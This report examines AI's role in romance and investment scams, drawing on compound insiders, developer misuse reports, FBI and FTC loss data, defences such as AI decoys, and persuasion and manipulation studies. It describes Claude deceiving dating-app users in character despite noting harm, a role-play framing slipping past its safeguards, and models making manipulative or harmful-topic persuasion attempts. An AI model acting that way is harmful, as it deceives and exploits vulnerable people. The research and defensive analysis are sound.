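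A platform has little time to stop a scam by closing the scammer's profile. Scam workers encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted app, partly to escape the platform's safeguards, and closing the profile after that doesn't end the conversation.

AI may also be making fake accounts easier to run. *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a warning from Human Security, which sells fraud protection, that AI is lowering the barriers to running phone farms. These are large collections of phones that let one operator control many accounts.

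Identity checks also depend on the platform's owner being willing to run them. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes a studio in China that, according to Anthropic, ran more than 20 versions of a dating app for American users. Three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. This was a different business from romance-baiting, but it shows that an operator who owns the platform can fill it with invented people. The hiring also suggests that live video was still hard to fake.

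### Bank delays

A bank can delay a suspicious payment or ask the customer about it, but it has to notice the payment first. When a thief breaks into an account, the bank may see an unfamiliar device or an odd login. In a romance scam, the customer makes the payment herself, using her own phone and password. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, explain that this makes the usual warning signs look normal. deRitis and Graham (2025), in *The Cost of Love*, write that romance scams often fail to trigger banks' existing risk monitoring.

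Recovering the money is difficult because fast payment systems let criminals move it on quickly. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle. In 2023, these banks reimbursed customers in only 12% of cases where the customer had been tricked into paying, compared with 38% of cases where the account had been used without permission.

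A delay gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to think, but it may do little for someone who is attached to the scammer. Fortune (2026) describes a woman called Jean, who knew "somewhere in the back of her mind" that the man she was writing to didn't exist. Everyone in her life had been warning her for months, and she still intended to send the money. One case can't show how often delays fail, but it shows that a victim may already have enough time and information.

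In the break-even model, banks that stop half of all payments halve the scammer's income from each conversation, which doubles the share of people who must agree to pay for him to break even. When a conversation costs $100, that share rises from 5% to 10%, which could put him out of business. At 20 cents, it rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, which hardly matters to him. The banks would still save victims half of the money they tried to send, but they could no longer count on making the scam unprofitable.

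### Warnings during the conversation

If a victim agrees to share her messages, software on her side can read the ones that the platform and the bank can't. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for the messaging app LINE that estimates which of seven stages a romance scam has reached, explains that stage and gives advice.

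Such advice can be accurate without changing what people think. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTMIND*, tested its effect on 98 people, who listened to a simulated call from a man claiming to be a prosecutor. One group had no help, and another got a single warning when the caller began asking about money. The third group read an AI's predictions, at each stage, of what the caller would say next. The idea is that people will find a scammer's line less convincing if they have just read a prediction of it.

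| Average suspicion | No warning | One warning | Predictions at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the caller asked for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| When he announced a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

The differences among the three groups were statistically significant only at these two late stages. Without a warning, people became less suspicious towards the end of the call, while a warning kept their suspicion higher. But the single warning did almost as well as the predictions, so the experiment is better evidence for warning people at the right moment than for the more elaborate system.

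Participants also knew from the start that the caller might be a scammer. Unlike Jean, they had no money at stake and no affection for him.

False alarms are a problem here too, since people learn to ignore them. Kim and colleagues tested commercial models, which wrongly flagged honest calls in an average of 24% of all test cases. Honest calls made up half of the dataset, so if the test had the same balance, the models flagged about half of the honest calls. These were older models, and the honest calls were deliberately difficult because they involved real police officers summoning people for questioning. Training small models on the scammers' typical sequence of moves reduced the 24% figure to about 2%.

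### Decoys that waste scammers' time

Defenders can also use AI decoys to make conversation take scammers more effort again. A decoy pretends to be a promising victim and keeps the scammer talking, but never pays. Herley calls a target that takes effort and yields nothing a false positive, and he suggested in 2012 that defenders might create such targets on purpose. The CHATTERBOX system has since shown that AI can play this role with real scammers.

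Satyam and colleagues model a contest in which both the scammer and the decoy are AI agents. The scammer can't tell at first whether it has found a victim or a decoy, and updates its estimate after each reply. If it becomes suspicious too easily, it abandons real victims, but if it is too trusting, it eventually tells a decoy where to send the money. The defender can then report that account, which often belongs to a "mule", someone the scammers have recruited to pass on stolen money.

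In the researchers' simulations, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up a large enough share of the people scammers meet. Under their main assumptions, the defender gains more if both sides improve at the same pace. Both results come from a model and depend on how much the researchers assume a scammer loses with each mistake.

A simpler calculation shows why that cost matters. Suppose 1% of real people pay $2,000, so a conversation with a real person brings in $20 on average. If each conversation costs $10, the scammer stops making money when half of his targets are decoys. If AI reduces the cost to 30 cents, decoys are almost useless, because they would have to make up 98.5% of his targets before he stopped making money.

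Exposing the scammer's accounts works much better. If every decoy also cost him an account worth $200, he would lose money once decoys made up 9% of his targets, even at 30 cents a conversation. Real decoys would not always expose an account, since scammers reveal it only late in the conversation and many would leave first. Still, an AI scammer can start another conversation for a few cents, but to replace a mule account he has to find someone willing to open one.

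## What criminals have been found doing with AI

By 2025, workers in Southeast Asia's scam compounds were using AI every day to write and translate, but people still ran the scams. The evidence comes mainly from interviews that Gressel and colleagues held with insiders between 2022 and 2025, and from AI developers' reports on scammers they caught using their models. In 2026, developers also described operations in which AI held much of the conversation itself.

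### Inside the compounds

Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 were more senior, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts. For safety, they took notes instead of making recordings.

The finding that 87% of staff handled first contact and trust-building comes from a single division in Myanmar. The researchers reconstructed the division from floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel staff. They consider first contact and trust-building easy to automate because the work is repetitive, scripted and done by text. The 87% is a share of jobs, not income, and the scam can't earn anything without the other 13%, who ran the division, took the targets' money and laundered it.

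From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported daily use of ChatGPT. The interviews show that ChatGPT was common among scam workers, but not how common, because the insiders weren't a random sample and some may have worked in the same compound.

Workers mostly used AI to translate messages, rewrite drafts in a particular style, and draft replies from the chat so far. They copied text back and forth by hand. Compounds also gave workers scripts to paste from, but a script can't respond to what the victim has just written.

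Translation may be the most valuable of these uses, because it lets a compound's workers pursue people whose language they don't speak. The persuasion contests don't measure this benefit, since the human persuaders in them already shared a language with their targets.

More automated methods were rarer, and fewer than 35% of the insiders described them. They included AI-written opening messages, shared collections of prompts that had worked well, and trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. The trafficked worker in the Associated Press investigation did the last of these on a large scale, chatting with more than 100 people at a time.

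Gressel and colleagues found reports of AI making first contact by itself, but nobody told them of an AI that did all the trust-building or ran a whole scam. Senior scammers kept the final stage for themselves, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work and the scammer has to deal with the victim's objections while operating the fake investment site.

No one interviewed described a fully automated scam, but this is weak evidence that none existed. The researchers found many of the insiders through organisations that help trafficked workers, and a scam run entirely by software would have no such workers to interview.

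### A dating scam that began with a chatbot

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a scam that had automated part of its conversation. The operation, very likely based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating agency to men in Indonesia.

1. **Receptionist.** Adverts on social media led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram.
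2. **Continued chat.** On Telegram, the receptionist's messages came partly from automated AI and partly from workers using ChatGPT.
3. **Missions.** A "mentor", who used ChatGPT to write and translate, pressed each man to complete a series of "missions" that required larger and larger payments.
4. **Final demand.** The scammers invented fees to collect one last large sum, then blocked the victim.

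The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analyse the accounts, and produce daily reports listing how much they hoped to eventually take from each target. Some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

OpenAI estimates that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". It based this mainly on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim. Scammers have little reason to lie in their own accounts, but a worker might exaggerate to please a supervisor.

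The report also seems to get a currency conversion wrong. A letter to a victim demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At about 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it would be roughly $1,200.

The case also does not show that the chatbot was especially persuasive. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason people responded, and men who click on an advert for a dating agency are already looking for someone to talk to.

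The same report covers a group that invented at least six law firms and offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to forge documents, including a lawyer's membership card. Their messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI again could not confirm this.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a later case, which began with a tip from WhatsApp. A Cambodian group ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. It used ChatGPT to create false identities, translate messages and draft internal notices, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026). The total losses are unknown, though some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. The group's accounts also generated material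 about human trafficking and forced criminal work, which suggests that the group was using AI alongside coerced workers rather than replacing them.

These cases fit the finding in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the groups the company banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods.

### Dating apps full of invented people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps. The studio used Claude to build the apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI characters, which talked with at least 25,000 people.

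Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time, or roughly 94 per user. Producing the same number in those two weeks would take about 117 people, each writing a message every 30 seconds for 12 hours every day.

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Conversations as the invented people | Claude |
| Suggested replies for the paid workers | A small model from another developer |
| Profile pictures | An image-editing model |
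| Choosing among the suggested replies | Paid workers |
| Live video calls and following users on social media | Paid workers |

The studio paid its workers for each message, video call and social media follow. The workers mainly served to make the app seem genuine, because a user who had seen one real person on video had less reason to doubt the other profiles. The software also generated fake "likes" and visitors, and tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

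Unlike a romance-baiting syndicate, the studio made its money from the conversation itself. Messages and matches used up an allowance, which users refilled by buying coins in the app. The studio could therefore profit from lonely people who would never have put money into a fake investment, and it had no reason to drop users for being poor or cautious as long as they kept buying coins.

Anthropic gives no figure for the losses and does not say how many of the 25,000 people paid. Some may have sent a few free messages and left. The case is good evidence that AI can keep up thousands of deceptive relationships at once, but it provides little evidence of how much money this brings in.

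Claude's safeguards did not stop the scheme. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the deception nor the charges were visible within a conversation. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but still replied in character. The scheme exposed real people to the same weakness that Squire found in her simulated furniture scam.

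A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had reported on a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence and wrote lines for scammers to send. The dating-app studio gave Claude a much larger role by letting it hold the conversations without a person choosing each message, although two cases reported by one AI developer don't establish a trend.

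### Spies who use the same methods

Some of the most automated social engineering in the September report was espionage. One group, whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage, used AI to research and register web addresses, send phishing emails and watch for successful break-ins. Its targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for these steps, so the AI still seems to have relied partly on a person to learn from failures.

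In another case, an operator in China who did not speak Arabic used Claude in a covert attempt to recruit people in Syria. The plan covered several days. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised the operator on the conversation. It refused some requests, including one for help running false identities on a large scale. As in the scam compounds, AI removed the need for someone who spoke the targets' language.

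### What developers can see

Developers' reports leave out scams run on open-weight models. A developer that finds a scam on its own service may see only part of it. The dating-app studio, for example, used models from several companies.

Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic writes that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it has found, not typical misuse, so readers of these reports are likely to overestimate how automated the average scam is. The number of published cases is also a poor guide to how many exist, because it depends on how hard the companies look and how much they report.

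A company's statistics can also make its product look better than it is. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This compares the number of uses rather than their effects, and a person may be checking one suspicious text while a scammer may be writing an advert that thousands of people will see. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises.

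Banning accounts interrupts a scam but may not end it. In an unrelated case from the September report, which involved biological research, an operator regained access within days of Anthropic banning its accounts.

Still, both the insiders and the developers describe AI translating and drafting messages, with people often taking over when money is at stake or when a target wants to see who they are talking to. The insiders rely on memory and the developers on account records, so they are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

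### The official figures

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received just over a million complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, the report also counts complaints that mention AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
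|---|---|---|---|
| All types | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to get a company to transfer money. The romance category includes calls in which a scammer imitates the voice of a relative in distress. The FBI puts losses to AI versions of these calls at just over $5 million.

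The romance row probably leaves out most romance-baiting, because each complaint can have only one crime type and romance-baiting victims lose their money in a fake investment. The FBI's figure for cryptocurrency investment fraud, $7.2 billion, is a better guide because the bureau's description of that crime largely matches romance-baiting.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects reports separately, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. About half of that money was lost to investment scams. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice.

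### Why the totals can't show how much AI caused

**Most victims never report.** *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) puts reported losses for 2024 at $12.5 billion and cites an FTC estimate of about $196 billion including unreported fraud. The FTC presents its estimate as an upper figure, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. If the estimate is right, victims reported only about 6% of what they lost. Reported losses would rise by a third if that share rose to 8%, even with no change in the amount of fraud. That is more than either agency's total rose in 2025.

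**Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI.** Someone who receives a well-written message has no way of knowing that ChatGPT translated it. Every insider Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using it daily, yet FBI complaints that mention AI account for only 2% of romance scam losses. The two groups don't match exactly, but the contrast suggests that the FBI's count misses a lot of AI use.

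The count can also be too high. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that refers to AI, so it could include someone who lost money on a fake investment in an AI company, even if the scammer didn't use AI. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't prove it, because there would be the same gap if the other frauds didn't involve AI.

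**Losses were already rising fast before ChatGPT.** OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, so it could have caused almost none of the increase before 2023.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Increase on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | – |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
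| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew faster in percentage terms in the two years before ChatGPT than in any year since, but the largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Neither comparison shows whether AI increased losses, because nobody knows what they would have been without it.

It is also hard to tell how much AI contributes to losses from individual types of fraud. Losses to romance scams, to which AI is well suited, rose by 38% in 2025, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. But among people aged 60 and over, losses to government impersonation roughly doubled, while losses to fake technical support rose by only 6%. AI could help with both, so something else must explain much of the difference.

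The amount criminals steal while using AI can be much larger than the amount AI adds to their thefts. Suppose a scam compound steals $10 million a year, then gives its workers ChatGPT and steals $11 million the next year, with everything else unchanged. AI was involved in the theft of all $11 million but caused only $1 million of it. A perfect record of which scammers used AI would give only the $11 million figure, but judging how much harm AI has added requires the $1 million figure.

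Estimating the second figure would require comparing similar operations with and without AI, or one operation before and after it adopted AI. The necessary records may exist, since the Cambodian dating scam used ChatGPT to analyse its accounts and report on each target every day. If police seized several years of these records, they could compare what each worker brought in before and after the change.

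## How persuasion and scam abilities are measured

No single test covers everything a scammer's AI agent has to do: get a reply, win trust, make a request and handle a refusal.

### What each kind of test can show

| Method | What goes in | What researchers score | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People, only some of whom talk to the AI | The difference in opinions or actions between groups | Paid volunteers, small stakes, a weak control group |
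| Contest with human persuaders | The same, plus people doing the AI's job | The AI's lead over those people | Unskilled opponents, or rules that suit one side |
| Simulated targets | A persuading model and a second model playing the target | How far the target's stated belief moves, or whether it agrees to pay | The target may yield to things that people resist, or resist things that work on people |
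| Scoring by another model | Transcripts and a list of tactics | How often each tactic appears | The judge's mistakes, and tactics that don't work |
| Staged scam | An agent with tools in an artificial online world | How many steps the agent completes, and the cost | Targets that comply too easily, as in *Cheap Date?*, where they were programmed to |

Tests with real people are the slowest and most expensive, and developers release new models every few months. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to rely on the cheaper tests, so it is important to know how closely those tests agree with the results from people.

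### Ranking seven models

Separate trials use different issues, participants and prompts, so they can't show which model is the most persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on the same task in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The first experiment ran in August 2025 and the second in November, and both included Grok 4.

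The models argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour or about lower university fees for undocumented immigrants. The researchers compared the share of people on the AI's side with the share in a control group. Half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half had a prompt asking for facts and evidence, the one that worked best in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

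The table gives the effects in November, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | Facts and evidence | Both prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, with Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok last. The August results were similar, although Grok narrowly beat GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

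But the ranking depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the other. Someone planning to misuse a model could try several prompts and keep the best, so a model's highest score may be a better measure of the risk than its average. GPT-5 and Claude were level on that measure.

The averages are also imprecise because the effects varied a lot between issues and between arguing for and against them. The estimates for the minimum wage alone are more precise. On that issue, Claude's lead of 6.0 points over Grok is clear, but its lead of 2.2 points over GPT-5 could be due to chance.

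The August experiment also compared the models with campaign advertising. On immigration, a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing the case raised support by 13.5 points, compared with an average of 20.3 for the four models. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study of theirs, in which a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants lowered this to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the models.

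That adjustment raises the AI's lead on the minimum wage from 3.9 points to 7.7. The immigration result is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to the video or the AI within one experiment.

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chatbots and advertisements in their earlier study, so they conclude that better models have now overtaken advertisements. The models did improve, but the conditions also became more favorable to them. The August chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 258 for the canvasser-like chatbots in the earlier study's first experiment. A conversation of that length also takes much longer than a one-minute video. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

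### Whether simulated targets respond as people do

A simulated target is useful for predicting persuasion only if it changes its mind for roughly the same reasons as a person. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this on real online debates in which the person who started the discussion confirms whether a reply changed their view. It compared those verdicts with the judgments of language models.

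The people and the model agreed only slightly, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the people and the model each said "yes" half the time, a kappa of 0.178 would mean they agreed in 59% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

People responded more than the models did to new content and assertive language, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and were well formatted. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If the same holds in scams, tests with simulated victims would underestimate how well romance scams work and overestimate how well impersonating a bank official works. This is an extrapolation, because the debates involved single replies about opinions.

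In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them to rate their belief after every message. They grouped the ratings of 84 people by pattern. The ratings of 44 people barely changed, while those of the other 40 changed a lot early on and then drifted partly back. Measuring belief only before and after the conversation would average these into a moderate shift that describes neither group well.

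The researchers then replaced the people with language models and tried a deliberately bad persuader. At every turn, it wrote only that the proposition was true, or that it was false. An ordinary model playing the target moved 7.6 points further on a 0–100 scale in response to these assertions than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the target's belief by less than a point, while repetition alone moved it by 89 points.

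This error can distort comparisons between models. Moore and colleagues ranked the repetitive program against five leading models, using two kinds of simulated target based on ordinary language models. The program came second with one kind of target and first with the other. A developer who trained a model to do well against such targets could produce one that just repeats itself.

They also built a target that keeps numerical beliefs and updates them by rule. Its belief that social media make people stupid, for example, might depend partly on whether short videos damage attention. It handles each message in three steps:

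1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and identifies which beliefs each one bears on.
2. A fixed rule raises or lowers those beliefs, and the change carries through to the main proposition.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

The repetitive program came last against this target. One would expect the same result with people, but the researchers didn't test the program on them, so that part of the comparison relies on a plausible assumption.

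The study's other evidence for the new target is mixed. GPT-5.4 rated its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for an ordinary model's, but these ratings come from another model. A more direct test measured how well each target reproduced the outcomes of particular people who had started with similar beliefs. Average errors were almost identical, at 0.143 for the new target and 0.145 for both of the others. The study is therefore better evidence against ordinary simulated targets than for this replacement.

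A perfectly rational target has a different weakness, because real people may also be persuaded through emotion, authority or errors of reasoning. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), humans were better than language models at persuading a rational bot whose values were hidden. The researchers therefore also had people play the bot's part, and concluded that models can persuade without planning around what the other person knows and wants, which a test using only the bot would have missed.

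Simulated users can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in Gemini's messages to simulated users than in those to real participants. A simulation may still show what a model will do, as in Squire's furniture scam, but it is a poor way to estimate how many people would pay.

### Attempts and successes

Some tests measure whether a model will try to persuade, regardless of how the target reacts. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduced a test that prompts models to argue for positions ranging from conspiracy theories to support for terrorism, and counts the attempts. The follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports that in August 2025 four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial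 topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. It also found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved and that Gemini had got worse.

"Improved" here means that a model refuses more often, though it could be just as persuasive as before when it complies. Scammers also rarely need a model to argue for anything that sounds extreme.

Akbulut and colleagues measured manipulation attempts and persuasive effects in the same conversations. A judge model checked Gemini 3 Pro's messages about public policy for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of messages when Gemini was told to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was told to persuade without deceiving. But Gemini was about equally effective on policy under both instructions.

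The results also differed by cue. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt tended to produce less change in belief, while those in which it maligned other people or cast doubt on the person's surroundings tended to produce more. These are correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. Even so, they are a good reason not to measure success by the number of manipulative cues. The count still matters because manipulation can wrong a person even when it fails.

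A judge model's ratings also need to be checked against people's. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 ratings from crowd workers, plus ratings from experts, on 499 messages. They had validated the judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't use it on conversations about health or finance. This was sensible, because "act today" may be false urgency in an investment chat but good advice in a medical one.

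Patterns in judges' ratings can also be easy to misread. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten persuasion strategies. Urging the person to take action outside the chat had the strongest association with changed opinions, and citing sources and numbers had almost none. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition once the person has begun to agree, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

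### What developers test, and what would make them act

Leading developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks that can hold up a release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "high" on any of these after safeguards were applied.

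OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It reserved the framework for risks it considered measurable, severe, and either sudden or irreversible. One argument for this is that most harm from persuasion builds up through many small events, and OpenAI can ban accounts as those events happen. But under the revised framework, no result in a persuasion test could by itself stop a release.

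Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite that September, announcing a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI's change. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

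Two different results would trigger action:

- **Alert threshold.** Google sets this lower, to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold. When a model crosses it, experts assess how close the model is and draw up a response. They can add safeguards, or raise the alert threshold if they decide that the danger is still remote.
- **Critical capability level.** This is the main threshold. Google can then release the model only after an internal body has reviewed a safety case, meaning a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model.

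The review can consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This is reasonable when judging how much danger one more model adds, but it also means that a careless competitor can make a release easier to justify.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the published test behind the threshold, a study of 610 people in Britain. Some participants talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read cards with arguments. Google compared the groups' changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the cards on most measures, but not detectably better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert threshold.

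Neither the framework nor that report gives a figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how much more persuasive a model would have to be to reach it. The comparison between the two Gemini models is also weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. Even with all 421 people in the AI condition talking to each model, the test would probably have detected a rise in compliance from 30% to 39%, but not a much smaller one. Several generations of models could each raise compliance by a few points without any of them looking clearly more persuasive than the last.

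Akbulut and colleagues later tested Gemini 3 Pro much more thoroughly, in nine studies with 10,101 participants. Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its manipulation tests on this kind of evaluation. The results differed between policy, finance and health, and participants in India often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States. A model that looks safe on British policy questions could therefore be more effective at manipulating people on other subjects or in other countries. The researchers list companionship and romance, the settings that matter most for romance-baiting, among those that still need testing.

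By October 2026, manipulation had become a substantial part of Google's safety reporting. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 14 pages on it, including an assessment against the threshold and tests by outsiders. The report's chapter on how well safeguards hold up has separate sections for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

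xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Anthropic's tests on simulated romance scams come closer to fraud than a debate about policy does, although their value as a forecast of real victims depends on how lifelike the simulated people are.

### How many people a test needs

Small differences matter to a scammer who writes to millions of people, but detecting them takes large samples. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new model raises the click rate on a phishing email from 3% to 4%. They can estimate the number of people they need in each group as

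$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two click rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect the difference four times out of five if it is real. The required sample is 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0384) / 0.0001, or about 5,300 people per group.

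| Rates to tell apart | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 |
| 0.4% and 0.8% | 5,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

In Braunschweig, the two generic emails had click rates of 3.7% and 4.1%. Each reached fewer than 2,000 people, and a comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least about 2 percentage points. One email could therefore still be noticeably better than the other.

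The rates in the last two rows of the table are closer to those at which people might lose money. At those rates, a test that measured losses would need thousands of people, even if one method produced twice as many victims as the other.

The formula also assumes that people respond independently, but colleagues warn each other about suspicious emails. To keep these warnings from affecting the comparison between versions, researchers could send everyone in a department the same version. But people in the same department tend to behave alike, so each person adds less information. With departments of 20 and a correlation of only 0.02 between colleagues, each group would need about 7,300 people instead of 5,300.

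### Scoring persistence

Persistence is harder to score than persuasion because a refusal usually ends the test. Three measures would cover most of it.

**Messages after a refusal.** Researchers could count the messages in which an agent keeps pursuing its goal after a person clearly says no. A new argument for the same request should count, but a reply such as "No problem, enjoy your evening" shouldn't. They should count messages sent after a "Maybe later" separately, because following up then is much less objectionable than following up after a refusal.

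**Return after silence.** For each silence of, say, 24 hours, the test would record whether the agent writes first, how long it waits, and how many unanswered messages it sends before stopping.

**Compliance by day** is the share of people who have complied by the end of each day. It shows whether the agent's actions work, while the other two measures describe the actions themselves.

To illustrate the last measure, suppose an agent asks 500 people to install an app and 400 refuse. It writes again to 200 of the 400, chosen at random, and doesn't contact the other 200, though their link still works. By the seventh day, 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second have installed the app. Persistence therefore raised compliance from 5% to 15%, or by 10 percentage points. If the agent sent each person in the first group four follow-up messages, it used 800 messages to gain 20 installations,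 or 40 messages per additional installation. Daily installation figures would show whether the fourth message had any effect.

The trial should also record how many people blocked the agent. An agent may gain a few installations on the second day but be blocked by many more people who would have agreed a week later.

None of the studies described here records all three measures, though some record something close to one of them.

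| Measure | Closest existing record | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Messages after a refusal | De Freitas and colleagues' coding of how companion apps reply to a goodbye | Only the first reply, and a goodbye isn't a refusal of a request |
| Return after silence | Feng and colleagues' reading of the code in twelve projects | They didn't run the systems |
| Compliance by day | The Chinese lender's record of debts recovered by the fifth day, the tenth day and later | The AI used a fixed calling schedule and is years out of date |

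The week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues couldn't record persistence after a refusal, because the request came on the last day.

### Why nobody can run a real scam as an experiment

The most direct test would be to have an agent try to defraud people and measure how much money they lose. Researchers can't do this, because they would be inflicting the harm they want to measure on people who had not agreed to risk it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act has a similar problem. The Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause significant harm or are likely to, and researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment.

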